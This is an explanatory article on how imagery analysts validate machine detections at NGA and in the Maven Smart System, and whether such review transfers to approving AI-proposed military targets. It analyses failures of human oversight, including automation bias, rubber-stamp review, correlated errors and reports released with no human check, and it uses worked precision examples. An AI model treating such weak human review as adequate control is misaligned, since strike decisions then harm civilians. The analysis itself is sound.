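# Imagery analysts and machine detection as a model for human review of AI-generated military targets

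## Imagery analysis, AI targeting and the case for comparing them

Imagery analysts interpret pictures taken by satellites, aircraft and drones, and report what the pictures show and how certain they are. Their work is part of geospatial intelligence (GEOINT), which uses imagery and location data to understand places and activity on the ground. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) leads this work in the United States. Since 2017, software has done part of the image examination. It marks an object in an image, proposes a label such as "tank", and attaches a confidence score. This output is called a detection, and the analyst's check of it against the image and other evidence is called validation.

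Armed forces now also use software that helps choose what to strike. Its defenders point to imagery analysts as people who work with machine output every day and stay in charge of the result. Whether the comparison holds depends on how the analysts check that output and whether a similar check happens before a strike.

### Why analysts could not keep up

Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, opens an argument for automation in *Sensing the Threat* with the photo interpreters who found Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. Most imagery analysis is more routine. Susan Kalweit, who held a similar post, sorted analysts' time by whether the place and the activity were already familiar. According to Lopez, in *Artificial Intelligence Can Free Imagery Analysts to Focus More on the Unknown*, analysts might spend as much as half their time on known activity at known places and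 less than a tenth on unfamiliar activity in unfamiliar places, where Kalweit thought human analysts were most useful. Her analysts welcomed help with identifying objects and spotting changes, but they did not want a machine to tell them what the activity meant.

Meanwhile, the volume of imagery grew. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's response, described analysts staring at video for six to eleven hours at a time, much as photo interpreters had worked in the Second World War, AIwire (2017) reported. Hiring another 1,000 analysts was neither realistic nor feasible, according to Trajectory Magazine's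 account of a Shanahan speech, *Acquiring Algorithmic Aptitude* (2017).

Even 1,000 analysts would have been too few. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. At that rate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 people.

### Project Maven and the two Mavens

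On April 26, 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work signed a memo creating the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, code-named Project Maven. The team began with six members, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Breaking Defense (2017) reported that Work wanted software to detect and classify objects in drone video and alert analysts to them, and new technology added to existing programmes in 90-day "sprints".

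The team started with 38 classes of object, mainly for the fight against the Islamic State. Its chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. He also said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", according to the Department of War's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. The software was supporting intelligence units in Iraq and Syria by the end of 2017, according to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), a review from the University of Southern Denmark. Google, an early partner, left after its employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir replaced it.

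In the division of labor Work pictured, machines would sort the data and people would make the decisions. Breaking Defense questioned this from the very start, because whoever prepares the options makes much of the decision, as good congressional aides know. That doubt still applies to the software that came later.

The name Maven now covers two things. NGA Maven is the computer-vision programme that produces detections from imagery and video. The Maven Smart System (MSS) is software that Palantir builds for commanders and their staffs, and it combines those detections with other intelligence, such as radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces, on a single map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, had 179 data sources, according to a count cited by CSIS. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target,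 compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the strike and watches the effects, all in the same interface.

According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency took over the imagery part of Maven in January 2023. CSIS dates the division of the project to 2022, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office also received part of it. NGA Maven became a "program of record", a formally approved programme in the Pentagon's budget, on November 7, 2023, according to Defense Daily's *Project Maven Transitions to Program of Record* (2023). In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered all oversight of MSS to move to the Chief Digital and AI Office, which it renamed the Super Intelligence Office that November, Newsroom America reported.

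Imagery analysis and AI targeting overlap in practice, because the same detection can end up in an analyst's report or on the screen of an officer who is choosing what to bomb. Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025) reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, credited NGA Maven with cutting one targeting cell's work, "from sensing to target engagement", from hours to minutes in an exercise.

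The second use has grown fast. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to officials at a conference, MSS grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The system helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

### Machine advice and the ways people misuse it

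MSS is an AI decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person who formally decides. CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, applies the term to ammunition resupply and the planning of daily air sorties as well as to targeting. Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish systems that describe data, predict, or recommend a course of action. MSS describes data when it draws a box around a truck, and recommends a course of action when it ranks the aircraft that could destroy the truck.

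Officials usually describe the human role with a phrase from engineering. "Humans are always in the loop in this process," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said of the Iran operations in April 2026, according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. A person is in the loop when the process stops until that person approves the next step, as when no detection enters a report until an analyst accepts it. A person is on the loop when the process runs by itself but the person can step in, as when detections go straight onto a shared map and an analyst deletes the bad ones. Both phrases describe a person's position in the process, and Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that neither position guarantees any particular quality of involvement and that people in either can become "rubber stamps".

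Automation bias is one way that happens. It is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, and it produces two kinds of error:

- A commission error is acting on wrong advice. The software labels a fuel truck as a missile launcher, and an analyst who could have told them apart reports a launcher.
- An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. The software marks nothing under a camouflage net, and the analyst moves on to the next image.

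People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a machine's advice when the advice is right or when the machine is more reliable than their own judgment. An analyst who has seen the software mistake a pier for a ship may later reject a correct detection of a ship. A warning to trust the machine less might therefore help some analysts but lead others to reject more correct detections.

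### The argument from precedent

Defenders of AI-assisted targeting can argue that a commander who reviews machine-proposed targets is in the same position as an analyst who reviews machine detections. Analysts accept, correct or reject detections every day, answer personally for what they report, and are still considered to be in control. With targets too, software does the searching and a trained person with legal responsibility makes the choice. If checking keeps analysts in control, the argument goes, it should keep commanders in control as well.

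Pierson summarizes the arrangement as "Machines see first. Humans decide," and compares it to radiology, where software makes the first pass over a scan and the doctor remains responsible for the diagnosis. Pierson also cites Army exercises in which automated detection shortened the targeting process and reduced the staff it needed while the unit, by Pierson's account, stayed within legal and policy limits. Admiral Cooper promised in March 2026 that in Iran, too, humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported. Defenders can also fairly point out that before Maven, some footage was never watched by anyone, so no analyst could have caught a mistake involving it.

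The precedent is less settled than it sounds. Pierson's main complaint is that American agencies still rely mostly on manual work. Analysts scan images by hand and treat automation as advisory even where the models do better, and they have little doctrine on how to handle a confidence score. NGA reports that Maven already produces large volumes of detections for operational users. Both accounts could be true of an agency halfway through a change. But the argument depends on analysts having a long and proven practice of checking machine output at scale, and by Pierson's account they don't have one yet.

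The CSIS explainer notes that MSS lets people validate AI labels, and infers that the system can speed up targeting decisions without sacrificing any rigor or judgment. That does not follow, because being able to reject a label helps only to the extent that people are ready to do so when the label is wrong.

### The objection

The objection is that validating a detection and approving a target are different acts, even if both involve a person looking at a box on a screen.

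Imagery analysis and AI targeting differ in what the person has to judge. An analyst has to decide whether an object is a tank, and can usually do so mostly from the image. Whoever approves a strike has to know whose tank it is, what it is doing there, who is nearby and whether the law permits an attack, none of which can be determined from even a perfect label. Targeting may also require a more specific identification. Pierson concedes that "tank" is often enough for analysis, whereas in targeting the difference between two Russian models, the T-72 and the T-90, can have legal consequences and affect the risk of escalation.

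Speed is the next difference. Whitworth said in 2025 that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, choosing and dismissing targets, which is one every 3.6 seconds. Twenty people sharing the work equally would have 72 seconds for each decision. Twenty is realistic because the Army's 18th Airborne Corps has used a cell of about that size to match a 2003 Iraq war cell with some 2,000 staff. CSIS and Breaking Defense both report this comparison as a measure of efficiency, but neither gives an error rate for either cell. Many observers worry about this speed, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

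Defenders of AI targeting can reasonably reply that software could leave staffs far more time for thought by removing drudgery. Cukor recalls that staffs once spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. But a commander can also use the saved hours to go after more targets. CSIS puts the number of targets in the first 24 hours in Iran at more than 1,000, ten times what was possible before MSS. That total doesn't show how much time each target received.

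Targeting staff also get narrower feedback than imagery analysts. An analyst who misreads an object may get another image of it the next day, or a colleague's correction, and NGA wants more of these corrections fed back into its models. Video after a strike can show that a building collapsed, but it may not show who was inside or whether the building was correctly identified in the target file. A reviewer who approves a wrong target might never find out, and so has little chance to learn which recommendations to distrust.

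### What makes a review meaningful

None of this proves that people cannot check machine-proposed targets well. It does mean that the presence of a person settles very little, so the check itself needs a standard. A meaningful review has four conditions:

- Evidence: the reviewer can see the image, its date and the other sources behind a recommendation, and has more to go on than a label and a score.
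- Time: the reviewer has long enough to examine that evidence, including on the busiest day.
- Skill: the reviewer can recognise a wrong recommendation, which takes knowledge of the subject and of how the software tends to fail.
- Authority: the reviewer can say no, and the no holds, even when a superior is waiting for targets.

A staff could meet all four on paper and still approve everything, so a further test is whether reviewers reject the recommendations that are wrong. The overall rejection rate does not show this. Suppose that ten of 100 proposed targets are wrong. A reviewer who rejects those ten has a rejection rate of 10 percent, and so does one who rejects ten sound targets and approves all the wrong ones. Telling them apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, either by planting known errors among the real cases or by investigating afterwards. In Harper's account,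 the figures that Pentagon officials gave in September 2026 covered users, targets and days, but not how many wrong targets reviewers had stopped.

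## How a machine detection becomes an analyst's finding

As of early 2024, US military software had recently located rocket launchers in Yemen, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). A launcher is a useful example to follow from image to report because it is small and mobile, and its owners try to hide it. The launcher described here is imaginary, but it goes through the main steps of NGA's process.

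| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Old images | Images in which people have marked and named the launchers |
| Training | Labelled images | A model that can mark launchers |
| Inference | A new image | Detections, each with a box, a label and a score |
| Queueing | All the detections | The detections that score above the threshold |
| Validation | A queued detection, the image and other evidence | Acceptance, correction or rejection |
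| Recording | The analyst's finding | A searchable record, which NGA calls a structured observation |
| Feedback | Records and corrections | New labels for the next round of training |

### Labelling and training

The process starts with people who draw boxes around launchers in old images and label what each box contains. In Project Maven's early days, they had to do this for drone video frame by frame, SpaceNews reported in 2024. That year, NGA was preparing to buy more than $700 million of labelling, probably over several years, according to a news summary on NGA's website. Worldwide spending on labelling in 2022 was an estimated $800 million. Whitworth called the planned purchase the largest of its kind in the US government, Defense One (2024) reported.

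If labellers mark fuel trucks as launchers, the model will tend to do the same. The labels also have to cover objects that could pass for launchers, which Pierson calls negative examples. A model trained on many launchers and few fuel trucks may mark any long vehicle with a cylinder on its back as a launcher. Pierson also says that security classification rules routinely keep developers from the imagery they need to retrain a model after an adversary changes its equipment or camouflage.

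During training, a computer adjusts the model until the boxes and names it produces match the labellers' as closely as possible. The model can pick up patterns in the background as well as in the object. If nearly all the labelled launchers stood on sand, the model may give the same launcher a low score in snow or among trees.

NGA keeps many models because it can tailor them to different situations, Whitworth said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis*. Another NGA tool, GAMBLER, lets troops in the field build a model for their own needs in hours or days instead of months, Whitworth said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025). This speed helps when a unit moves from desert to forest, but it leaves less time to test the new model.

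Whitworth told reporters at the Defense Writers Group (2024) that clever adversaries would confound some of the models' training data and results. He was relying on analysts with ten to forty years of experience to notice this and recalibrate the models.

### From a new image to the analyst's queue

A satellite photographs the area where the launcher is parked, and the software runs the new image through the trained model, a step engineers call inference. For this vehicle, the model produces the detection "missile launcher, 0.62".

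The launcher takes up almost none of the picture. Whitworth likes to compare the problem with a passport kiosk, where the traveller's face fills about 80 percent of the camera's view. He told The Cipher Brief that the objects NGA looks for fill about a fiftieth of one percent of the image. The corrected transcript of a Washington AI Network podcast (2023) gives the figure as one five-millionth of one percent. The two figures differ by a factor of 100,000, and Whitworth warned listeners not to calculate a satellite's resolution from his numbers, so they are best taken as illustrations. Each shed, rock and shadow in the rest of the image could cause a false detection.

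A good decoy looks like a real launcher from above, so the software may score it just as highly. It may also miss a launcher hidden under a net. The software can also label an object correctly but put it in the wrong place, and Whitworth has said that a detection without an accurate location is a problem, however good the software is at detecting.

Correct detections also go out of date. A launcher may drive away an hour after the satellite passes, and processing delays make this problem worse. In August 2024 Whitworth said that Maven's growing load of models and detections was running on about as much computing power as in 2016 or 2017, which slowed it down. By May 2025 he was claiming that latency, the time lag in running inference, had improved by 80 percent in about a year. He called the speed of inference the best measure of what kind of year the agency was having, though it doesn't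 measure whether detections are correct.

Someone then has to choose which detections people will see. A detection reaches an analyst only if its score is above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, the launcher at 0.62 stays hidden, while a fuel truck that the software has marked "missile launcher, 0.74" joins the queue. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 brings in the launcher, along with more mistakes. Two measures describe this trade-off:

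- Recall is the share of the real launchers that the software finds.
- Precision is the share of the "launcher" detections that really are launchers.

Suppose a set of images contains ten launchers. At a threshold of 0.7, the software shows eight detections, of which six are right, so recall is 60 percent and precision is 75 percent. At 0.6, it shows 20 detections, of which nine are right, so recall rises to 90 percent and precision falls to 45 percent. The better threshold depends on the analyst's task and time. An analyst watching for a surprise attack might accept many false alarms to avoid missing a launcher, but one with ten minutes to look through the queue might not.

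An analyst can read a confidence score of 0.62 as a 62 percent chance that the detection is correct only if someone has checked the model's past detections against the truth and found that about 62 of every 100 detections with that score were correct. A model that passes this test on images of desert may fail it on images of snow.

NGA gets millions of detections a day, according to Whitworth. Two million a day would be about 125 for each of the agency's nearly 16,000 employees, including those who never look at imagery. NGA therefore uses AI to help sift the detections, so software may sort the output of other software before an analyst sees any of it. The load will probably grow, since Whitworth's successor told Congress that the volume of data coming into the agency will more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (Bredenkamp, 2026, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*).

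### How an analyst checks the box

With the threshold at 0.6, the launcher appears on an analyst's screen. The analyst first examines the vehicle in the raw image, without relying on the label. The analyst can measure its length, count its axles if the image is sharp enough, and estimate its height from its shadow, then compare the results with the dimensions and distinguishing features listed in recognition guides for military equipment.

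Earlier images of the site show whether the vehicle is new. A "launcher" that has stood in one spot for three years without leaving tracks may be a decoy or a wreck. An analyst with long experience of one place knows what normally happens there and can tell when something has changed.

Other sensors can answer questions that an ordinary photograph can't. NGA's guide to its capabilities describes several:

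- Radar works by day or night and in almost any weather, so it can show a vehicle under cloud.
- Infrared sensors pick up heat. A warm engine is evidence against an inflatable decoy.
- Hyperspectral sensors record hundreds of bands of light. Some materials reflect light at very specific frequencies, which may help to separate painted steel from plywood.
- Full-motion video shows behaviour, such as a crew raising the launcher.

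These sources help only if they cover the right place at about the right time. An infrared image from last week is of little use in assessing a vehicle that arrived this morning.

The analyst then reports the finding in graded terms such as "confirmed", "probable" or "possible". Whitworth told the Washington AI Network that these words frustrate readers, but that each has a defined meaning. The analyst's term reflects all the evidence, whereas the software's score rates only how well one patch of an image matches what the model learned. After getting a radar pass and checking last month's images, an analyst might call the 0.62 detection a confirmed launcher. A detection with a score of 0.95 might be reported as only "possible" if everything about it except its shape suggests a decoy.

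A second analyst can also read the image. This helps most if the second analyst has not yet seen the label or the first analyst's answer, since people who know the expected answer tend to find it. Whitworth has suggested giving this job to software, because analysts in a crisis sometimes work for 18 hours and get tired, and a model could double-check their work. The machine would then look for what the person missed, which reverses the usual order.

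How carefully the analyst validates a detection can matter a great deal. Other kinds of intelligence often add confidence, but Whitworth said in 2023 that the visual evidence alone is sometimes good enough to drop a bomb on. In 2025 he told The Cipher Brief that he always wanted several overlapping sources.

However careful, this check can only remove false alarms. To learn what the software misses, someone has to search images without its help.

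### Recording the finding and retraining the model

The analyst records the launcher as a structured observation, in a format that other analysts can search and index. One record might mean little, but 50 could show that launchers leave a base every Thursday. Asked about Gaza, Whitworth told the Defense Writers Group that one regular product had once taken about 600 hours of staff time, and that computer vision and better record-keeping had cut that to about 200. He gave no figures for errors before or after the change.

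Records take time to make, and Whitworth said in Via Satellite's *NGA Embraces AI to Help Manage Increase in Data* that they "don't come cheaply", especially with so many detections. To turn a record into a label, the analyst must also mark the object in a form that the model can learn from. Whitworth described this as an extra burden on analysts' time, on top of their existing work on targeting, warning and safety.

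ASPEN, NGA's programme for modernizing analysts' workflow, should reduce that burden. Maven relied for years on contractors to label images, but ASPEN's manager told SpaceNews that government analysts would label them as part of their normal work. NGA also wants to improve how it turns structured observations into labels. An analyst who changes "launcher" to "fuel truck" would then improve the next version of the model.

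This only works if the validation was sound. If a hurried analyst accepts the fuel truck as a launcher, the mistake goes into the archive, where it becomes part of what later analysts take to be normal at that site. It may also become a training label, which may make the next model more confident that such trucks are launchers.

### Measured accuracy

Public accuracy figures are scarce and measure different things. Maven's first product went to the Middle East in December 2017 to analyse video from ScanEagle drones. A week into the combat trials, it could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*.

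In the most widely quoted comparison between people and Maven, Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 percent of the time. Maven's rate was about 60 percent, and less than 30 percent in snow. Telling a tank from other vehicles is harder than telling a vehicle from a building, so the drop from 80 percent in 2017 to 60 percent doesn't mean the software got worse. The comparison between people and software is also hard to interpret without knowing which images were used, how long the people had, and how often each reported a tank where there was none.

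The comparison is also nearly three years old, a long time in computer vision, so it may not describe Maven today. NGA now claims that Maven's models have been improved "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". That may well be true for many objects in good conditions. But NGA's web page gives no percentages or test conditions for the claim, and a high average could still include poor results in snow.

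NGA has said more about volume. Analysts sorted through 40 percent more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says*. The figure is the agency's own claim and doesn't show how closely analysts looked at the extra images.

### Approving the models and training the users

Few individual analysts could test a model properly, so NGA has begun to do it centrally. In August 2024 it announced a pilot, the Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM). Accreditation evaluates "the methodology and robustness" of how a programme develops and tests its models, according to NGA (2024). Which of the four levels applies depends on the mission and on how much the model does by itself. A model that only suggests places to look would presumably need a lower level than one that produces reports.

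Whitworth said he would expect any model that supports a formal GEOINT judgment, such as "confirmed" or "probable", to be accredited. In May 2025 he announced the first two accreditations, for a model that NGA Maven uses and a model from an intelligence community partner. Each candidate has to meet criteria for a "model card", a document that typically describes the model's purpose, how its developers tested it and where it performs badly. Two is a small number for an agency with, in Whitworth's words, "a lot of models". He promised to keep the process swift.

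An analyst can learn from accreditation that a model passed suitable tests, and might learn from a good model card that nobody tested it in snow. But accreditation doesn't establish whether the vehicle in this morning's image is a launcher, and a pass from last year may be less relevant if an adversary has since repainted its vehicles.

NGA's GEOINT Responsible AI Training is for both the people who write the software and those who use it. NGA held pilot classes in April and May 2024, with lessons adapted to each group, and everyone who takes the certification must sign a pledge to develop or use AI responsibly. *Want to join NGA?* (Novelly, 2026) reports that current NGA employees were getting new AI training in June 2026. Such training could help analysts a good deal if it includes practice on wrong detections. A signed pledge is weaker evidence that people can spot a mislabeled fuel truck,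 because it records only what they intend to do.

### Reports that no analyst has touched

Some of NGA's intelligence now reaches its readers without an analyst validating it. Freedberg (2025) reported in Breaking Defense that the agency had adopted a standard template for such products, with the words "machine-generated GEOINT". Whitworth said that no human takes part in producing or distributing them. Their readers include combat commanders, the defense secretary and the president.

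The template includes a matrix that shows which steps the software did. It separates exploitation of the image (finding and interpreting what is in it) from dissemination of the result. An analyst may still have examined the launcher if only the dissemination was automatic, but nobody did if the exploitation was automatic too. Software also fills in the matrix. NGA declined to publish the template or the full wording.

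People still have some influence on a fully automatic report. They labelled the training images and may have accredited the model. After the report goes out, a reader can ask questions about it, which Whitworth gave as a reason for the report's label. But the reader is then the first person to judge whether the launcher is real, and may not have earlier images of the site or the skill to interpret them. Whitworth said in the same speech that models doing work such as targeting and warning may need the "humility" to accept a human double-check, which can only happen after publication if the report is fully automatic.

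Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, who took over from Whitworth in November 2025, promised that people will stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most", according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'blueprint' coming soon to NGA to help 'operationalize' GEOINT* (2026). Her promise does not rule out making other decisions without a person in the loop. At the time, NGA was still finalizing its plan to become an "AI first" organization.

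### Should analysts mainly validate?

Imagery professionals disagree about whether checking machine detections is a good job for an analyst. In *Human-On-The-Loop*, part of a 2020 report on the state of the profession, Arthur, Ayers and two colleagues criticized automation projects that treat people and machines as interchangeable and leave people to "simply validate the results". Three of the four worked at NGA.

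Analysts learn to recognise faint signs of activity by looking at the same places repeatedly and building up a mental picture of each. Arthur and colleagues worry most that analysts will become less sensitive to those signs if software does most of the looking. They compare analysts to London taxi drivers, whose years of learning the streets are associated with measurable differences in the brain, while people who follow a navigation app remember fewer routes. The comparison is suggestive, but evidence from driving does not show how quickly imagery analysts lose their skill, or whether an hour of unaided practice a day would preserve it.

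The paper instead proposes interdependent work, in which analysts and software each do what they are better at and make up for the other's weaknesses. It calls this "human-on-the-loop", though the cooperation it describes is closer than a person standing by to intervene. Software would handle repetitive searches because it doesn't tire. Analysts would set its priorities, deal with the unexpected and work out what caused what. In the launcher example, an analyst might notice fresh tracks at a barracks, use the software to find every similar vehicle within 50 kilometres, and then study the two sites where the results make no sense. The paper also recommends that NGA measure the quality of the decisions that people and machines reach together, because separate scores for the analyst and the model would not reveal it.

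Pierson, by contrast, wants machine detection to be the default and analysts to have to justify scanning an image by hand. Pierson attributes part of the resistance to anxiety about status, since analysts earn recognition for exceptional judgment and not for supervising software, but accepts that caution is reasonable while analysts remain personally accountable and have no agreed rules for handling machine error. Pierson's remedy is to write those rules and free analysts to work on meaning and intent. Arthur and colleagues also want people to concentrate on meaning, but they doubt that analysts can understand a place well if they have stopped looking at it closely.

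Both ways of working can miss targets. Bloomberg's old figures can be read, generously, as rates of finding tanks. On that reading, if software finds 60 of 100 tanks and analysts look only at what it found, they can report at most 60. Working by hand, they would find 84, but only in the images they had time to open. Machine-first work is better when most imagery would otherwise go unseen, and worse for a small number of important sites that analysts could watch themselves. Better software would narrow the gap at those sites but would not remove the worry about skill.

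Whitworth's plans depend on that skill. He calls the software an "entry level machine" and counts on veterans, some with more than 40 years at the agency, to coach it and to notice when an adversary has fooled it. Those veterans spent much of their careers examining images by hand. If the machine takes over the entry-level work, NGA will need another way to train the veterans' replacements.

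## What error rates and review time do to the result

Even an analyst with forty years of experience can validate only what the software shows, and most detections can be wrong even when the software is good. Precision depends on three quantities:

- The base rate is the share of the examined objects that really are what the system is looking for.
- Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of real targets found.
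- The false-positive rate is the share of all the other objects that the software wrongly marks as targets.

The formula is:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction is the correct detections, and the bottom is all the detections, both as shares of the objects examined.

### A worked example

Suppose software searches 10,000 vehicles for missile launchers, and 100 of them, or 1 percent, are launchers. The software has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 2 percent. These figures are invented. The software marks 90 of the launchers, but also 198 of the 9,900 other vehicles. Of its 288 detections, 90 are right, so its precision is 31 percent.

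More than two-thirds of the software's detections are wrong, although it sorts 9,792 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly and the developer could truthfully advertise it as 98 percent accurate. There are 99 other vehicles for every launcher, so a small error rate among them produces more false detections than there are launchers.

The same software's precision varies with the share of vehicles that are launchers. It would be 83 percent around a missile base where 10 percent of vehicles are launchers, but 4 percent in a farming district where one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher. Precision measured on images with many launchers is therefore a poor guide to precision in a region with few.

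### Adding the reviewer

A careful analyst reviews the 288 detections and accepts 95 percent of the true ones and 10 percent of the false ones. The final list has about 105 vehicles, of which 20 are not launchers, so 19 percent of it is wrong, down from 69 percent before the review.

If the analyst defers more to the software and accepts 40 percent of the false detections, about 79 of them reach the final list, and 48 percent of that list is wrong. This analyst still rejects 43 percent of everything the software proposes, so the rejection rate alone would make the review look rigorous.

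An experiment with planted errors suggests that 40 percent could be realistic, though the task was very different from imagery analysis. *EduPanel* (2026) describes AI agents that rate teaching videos and reports a test of whether experts noticed when the ratings were wrong. The experts caught 51 percent of the planted false positives and disputed 10 percent of the correct ratings. If analysts performed the same way on the 288 detections, 54 percent of the entries on the resulting list would be wrong.

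Reviewers can also reject correct detections. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, had 122 airport screeners examine X-ray images of bags with help from simulated explosives detectors. One detector had a precision of 30 percent, almost the same as the invented launcher software. Screeners who used it ignored about half of its true alarms on explosives that were hard to see. At that rate, reviewers would reject about 45 of the 90 true launcher detections.

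The screeners followed correct alarms more often than false ones and cleared most of the false ones, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre that ran the study. Overall, they followed alarms about as often as the alarms were correct. They followed 48 percent of alarms from a detector with 50 percent precision, and 28 to 32 percent from detectors with 30 percent precision. CASRA estimates that 1 to 2 percent of images at real checkpoints contain explosives, nearly all of them simulated for tests. At that base rate, the formula gives the detector in the experiment a precision of only 4 to 8 percent.

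None of this affects the ten launchers that the software missed, because they never reach the reviewer. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) describes the same problem in legal documents drafted by AI. A lawyer can check a citation in the draft, but can find a missing one only by redoing the research. An analyst who opens the whole image might notice an unmarked launcher, but a false detection elsewhere could make that less likely. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) found that professional screeners missed more knives when an explosives detector had marked a different part of the same bag.

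### Raising the threshold

Raising the threshold is one remedy for a queue full of false detections. If this lowers sensitivity to 70 percent and the false-positive rate to 0.2 percent, the software shows 70 launchers and about 20 other vehicles.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True detections | 90 | 70 |
| False detections | 198 | 20 |
| Precision | 31% | 78% |
| Launchers the reviewer never sees | 10 | 30 |
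| Share of final list wrong, careful reviewer | 19% | 3% |
| Share of final list wrong, deferential reviewer | 48% | 11% |

Raising the threshold protects the list from a deferential reviewer much better than extra care at the lower threshold does, but it leaves 20 more launchers unseen. That may be a good trade for someone choosing what to bomb, since striking a false target can kill civilians, but not for an analyst watching for a surprise attack. The two may be using detections from the same model, but a single threshold will suit at most one of them.

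Huegli and colleagues write that designers usually set airport detectors to catch more explosives and accept more false alarms. They report that current machines of the type they studied catch 75 to 90 percent of explosives and raise alarms on 6 to 20 percent of harmless bags.

### Why the error rates don't multiply

Multiplying the software's error rate by the analysts' gives the combined rate only if their errors are independent. Suppose analysts looking at random vehicles, without any software, mistake 5 percent of the vehicles that aren't launchers for launchers. Multiplying that by the software's 2 percent would give 0.1 percent, or about ten false launchers among 9,900 vehicles.

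But the 198 vehicles that analysts review are ones the software has already mistaken for launchers, not a random sample. Many of them will be fuel trucks and decoys, and each arrives with a box around it and the label "launcher". The result depends on how often the analyst accepts a wrong detection. The deferential analyst accepts 40 percent of them, which lets through 79 false launchers, eight times as many as the multiplication predicts.

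Missed targets have the same problem. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) modelled it mathematically for radiologists who use software to help find breast cancer. If the person and the software search separately, the chance that both miss a cancer is the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance term, which is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases.

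In another invented example, 50 launchers are in the open and 50 are under nets. The analyst and the software each find every launcher in the open and miss 40 percent of those under nets, so each misses 20 percent overall. Multiplying those two overall rates gives 4 launchers out of 100 missed by both. The actual number is 40 percent of 40 percent of the 50 under nets, which is 8, and covariance accounts for the other 4.

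Strigini and colleagues doubted that people search separately once they can see the software's marks, so they proposed measuring two human failure rates, one for cases where the software succeeds and one for cases where it fails. A test of analysts working alone does not measure either rate.

Shared data makes the overlap worse and makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. In the first launcher example, a launcher is 45 times as likely as another vehicle to trigger a detection (90 percent against 2 percent). A detection raises the odds of a launcher from 1:99 to 45:99, which is the same 31 percent precision as before. If the analyst's own look were equally accurate and independent, it would multiply the odds by another 45 and raise the probability of a launcher to 95 percent. If the analyst is only responding to the same long shape with a cylinder on its back that the detector responded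 to, the probability stays at 31 percent.

Professionals do make this mistake. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave chest X-rays to 227 radiologists, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. They also gave the AI too little weight. Its predictions were more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' average performance. Clinical history did, because it contained information that the X-ray lacked. (The study measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, since many chest conditions have no definitive test.)

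For an imagery analyst, a radar pass or last month's image serves the same purpose as a patient's clinical history. CASRA similarly advises airports to have screeners send every bag that triggers an alarm to a second search if the detector's precision is below 50 percent. In that search, someone tests the bag for traces of explosives or opens it.

A second model may be a weaker check than a person. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to spot synthetic images among possible legal evidence. Across 999 images, the correlation in which images they got right or wrong was 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. That supports keeping a person in the process. But the correlation between people and models was still above zero, so they failed on the same images more often than multiplying their error rates would predict.

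### How long the review takes

Some reviewers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each AI-generated target in Gaza. At that rate, one analyst would review the 288 detections in 96 minutes. At ten minutes each, the review would take 48 hours, or six eight-hour shifts.

An analyst with ten minutes might be able to measure the vehicle, open earlier images of the site and look for a radar pass. With 20 seconds, the analyst can do little more than compare the label with the shape in the box, which is roughly what the software has already done.

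A staff could review every detection for 20 seconds, then spend ten minutes on each one accepted. At the careful reviewer's acceptance rates, this would take about 19 hours. The saving depends on whether anyone can be that careful in 20 seconds, and a launcher wrongly rejected in the first review would not get the second. Raising the threshold also saves time, since reviewing 90 detections for ten minutes each takes 15 hours.

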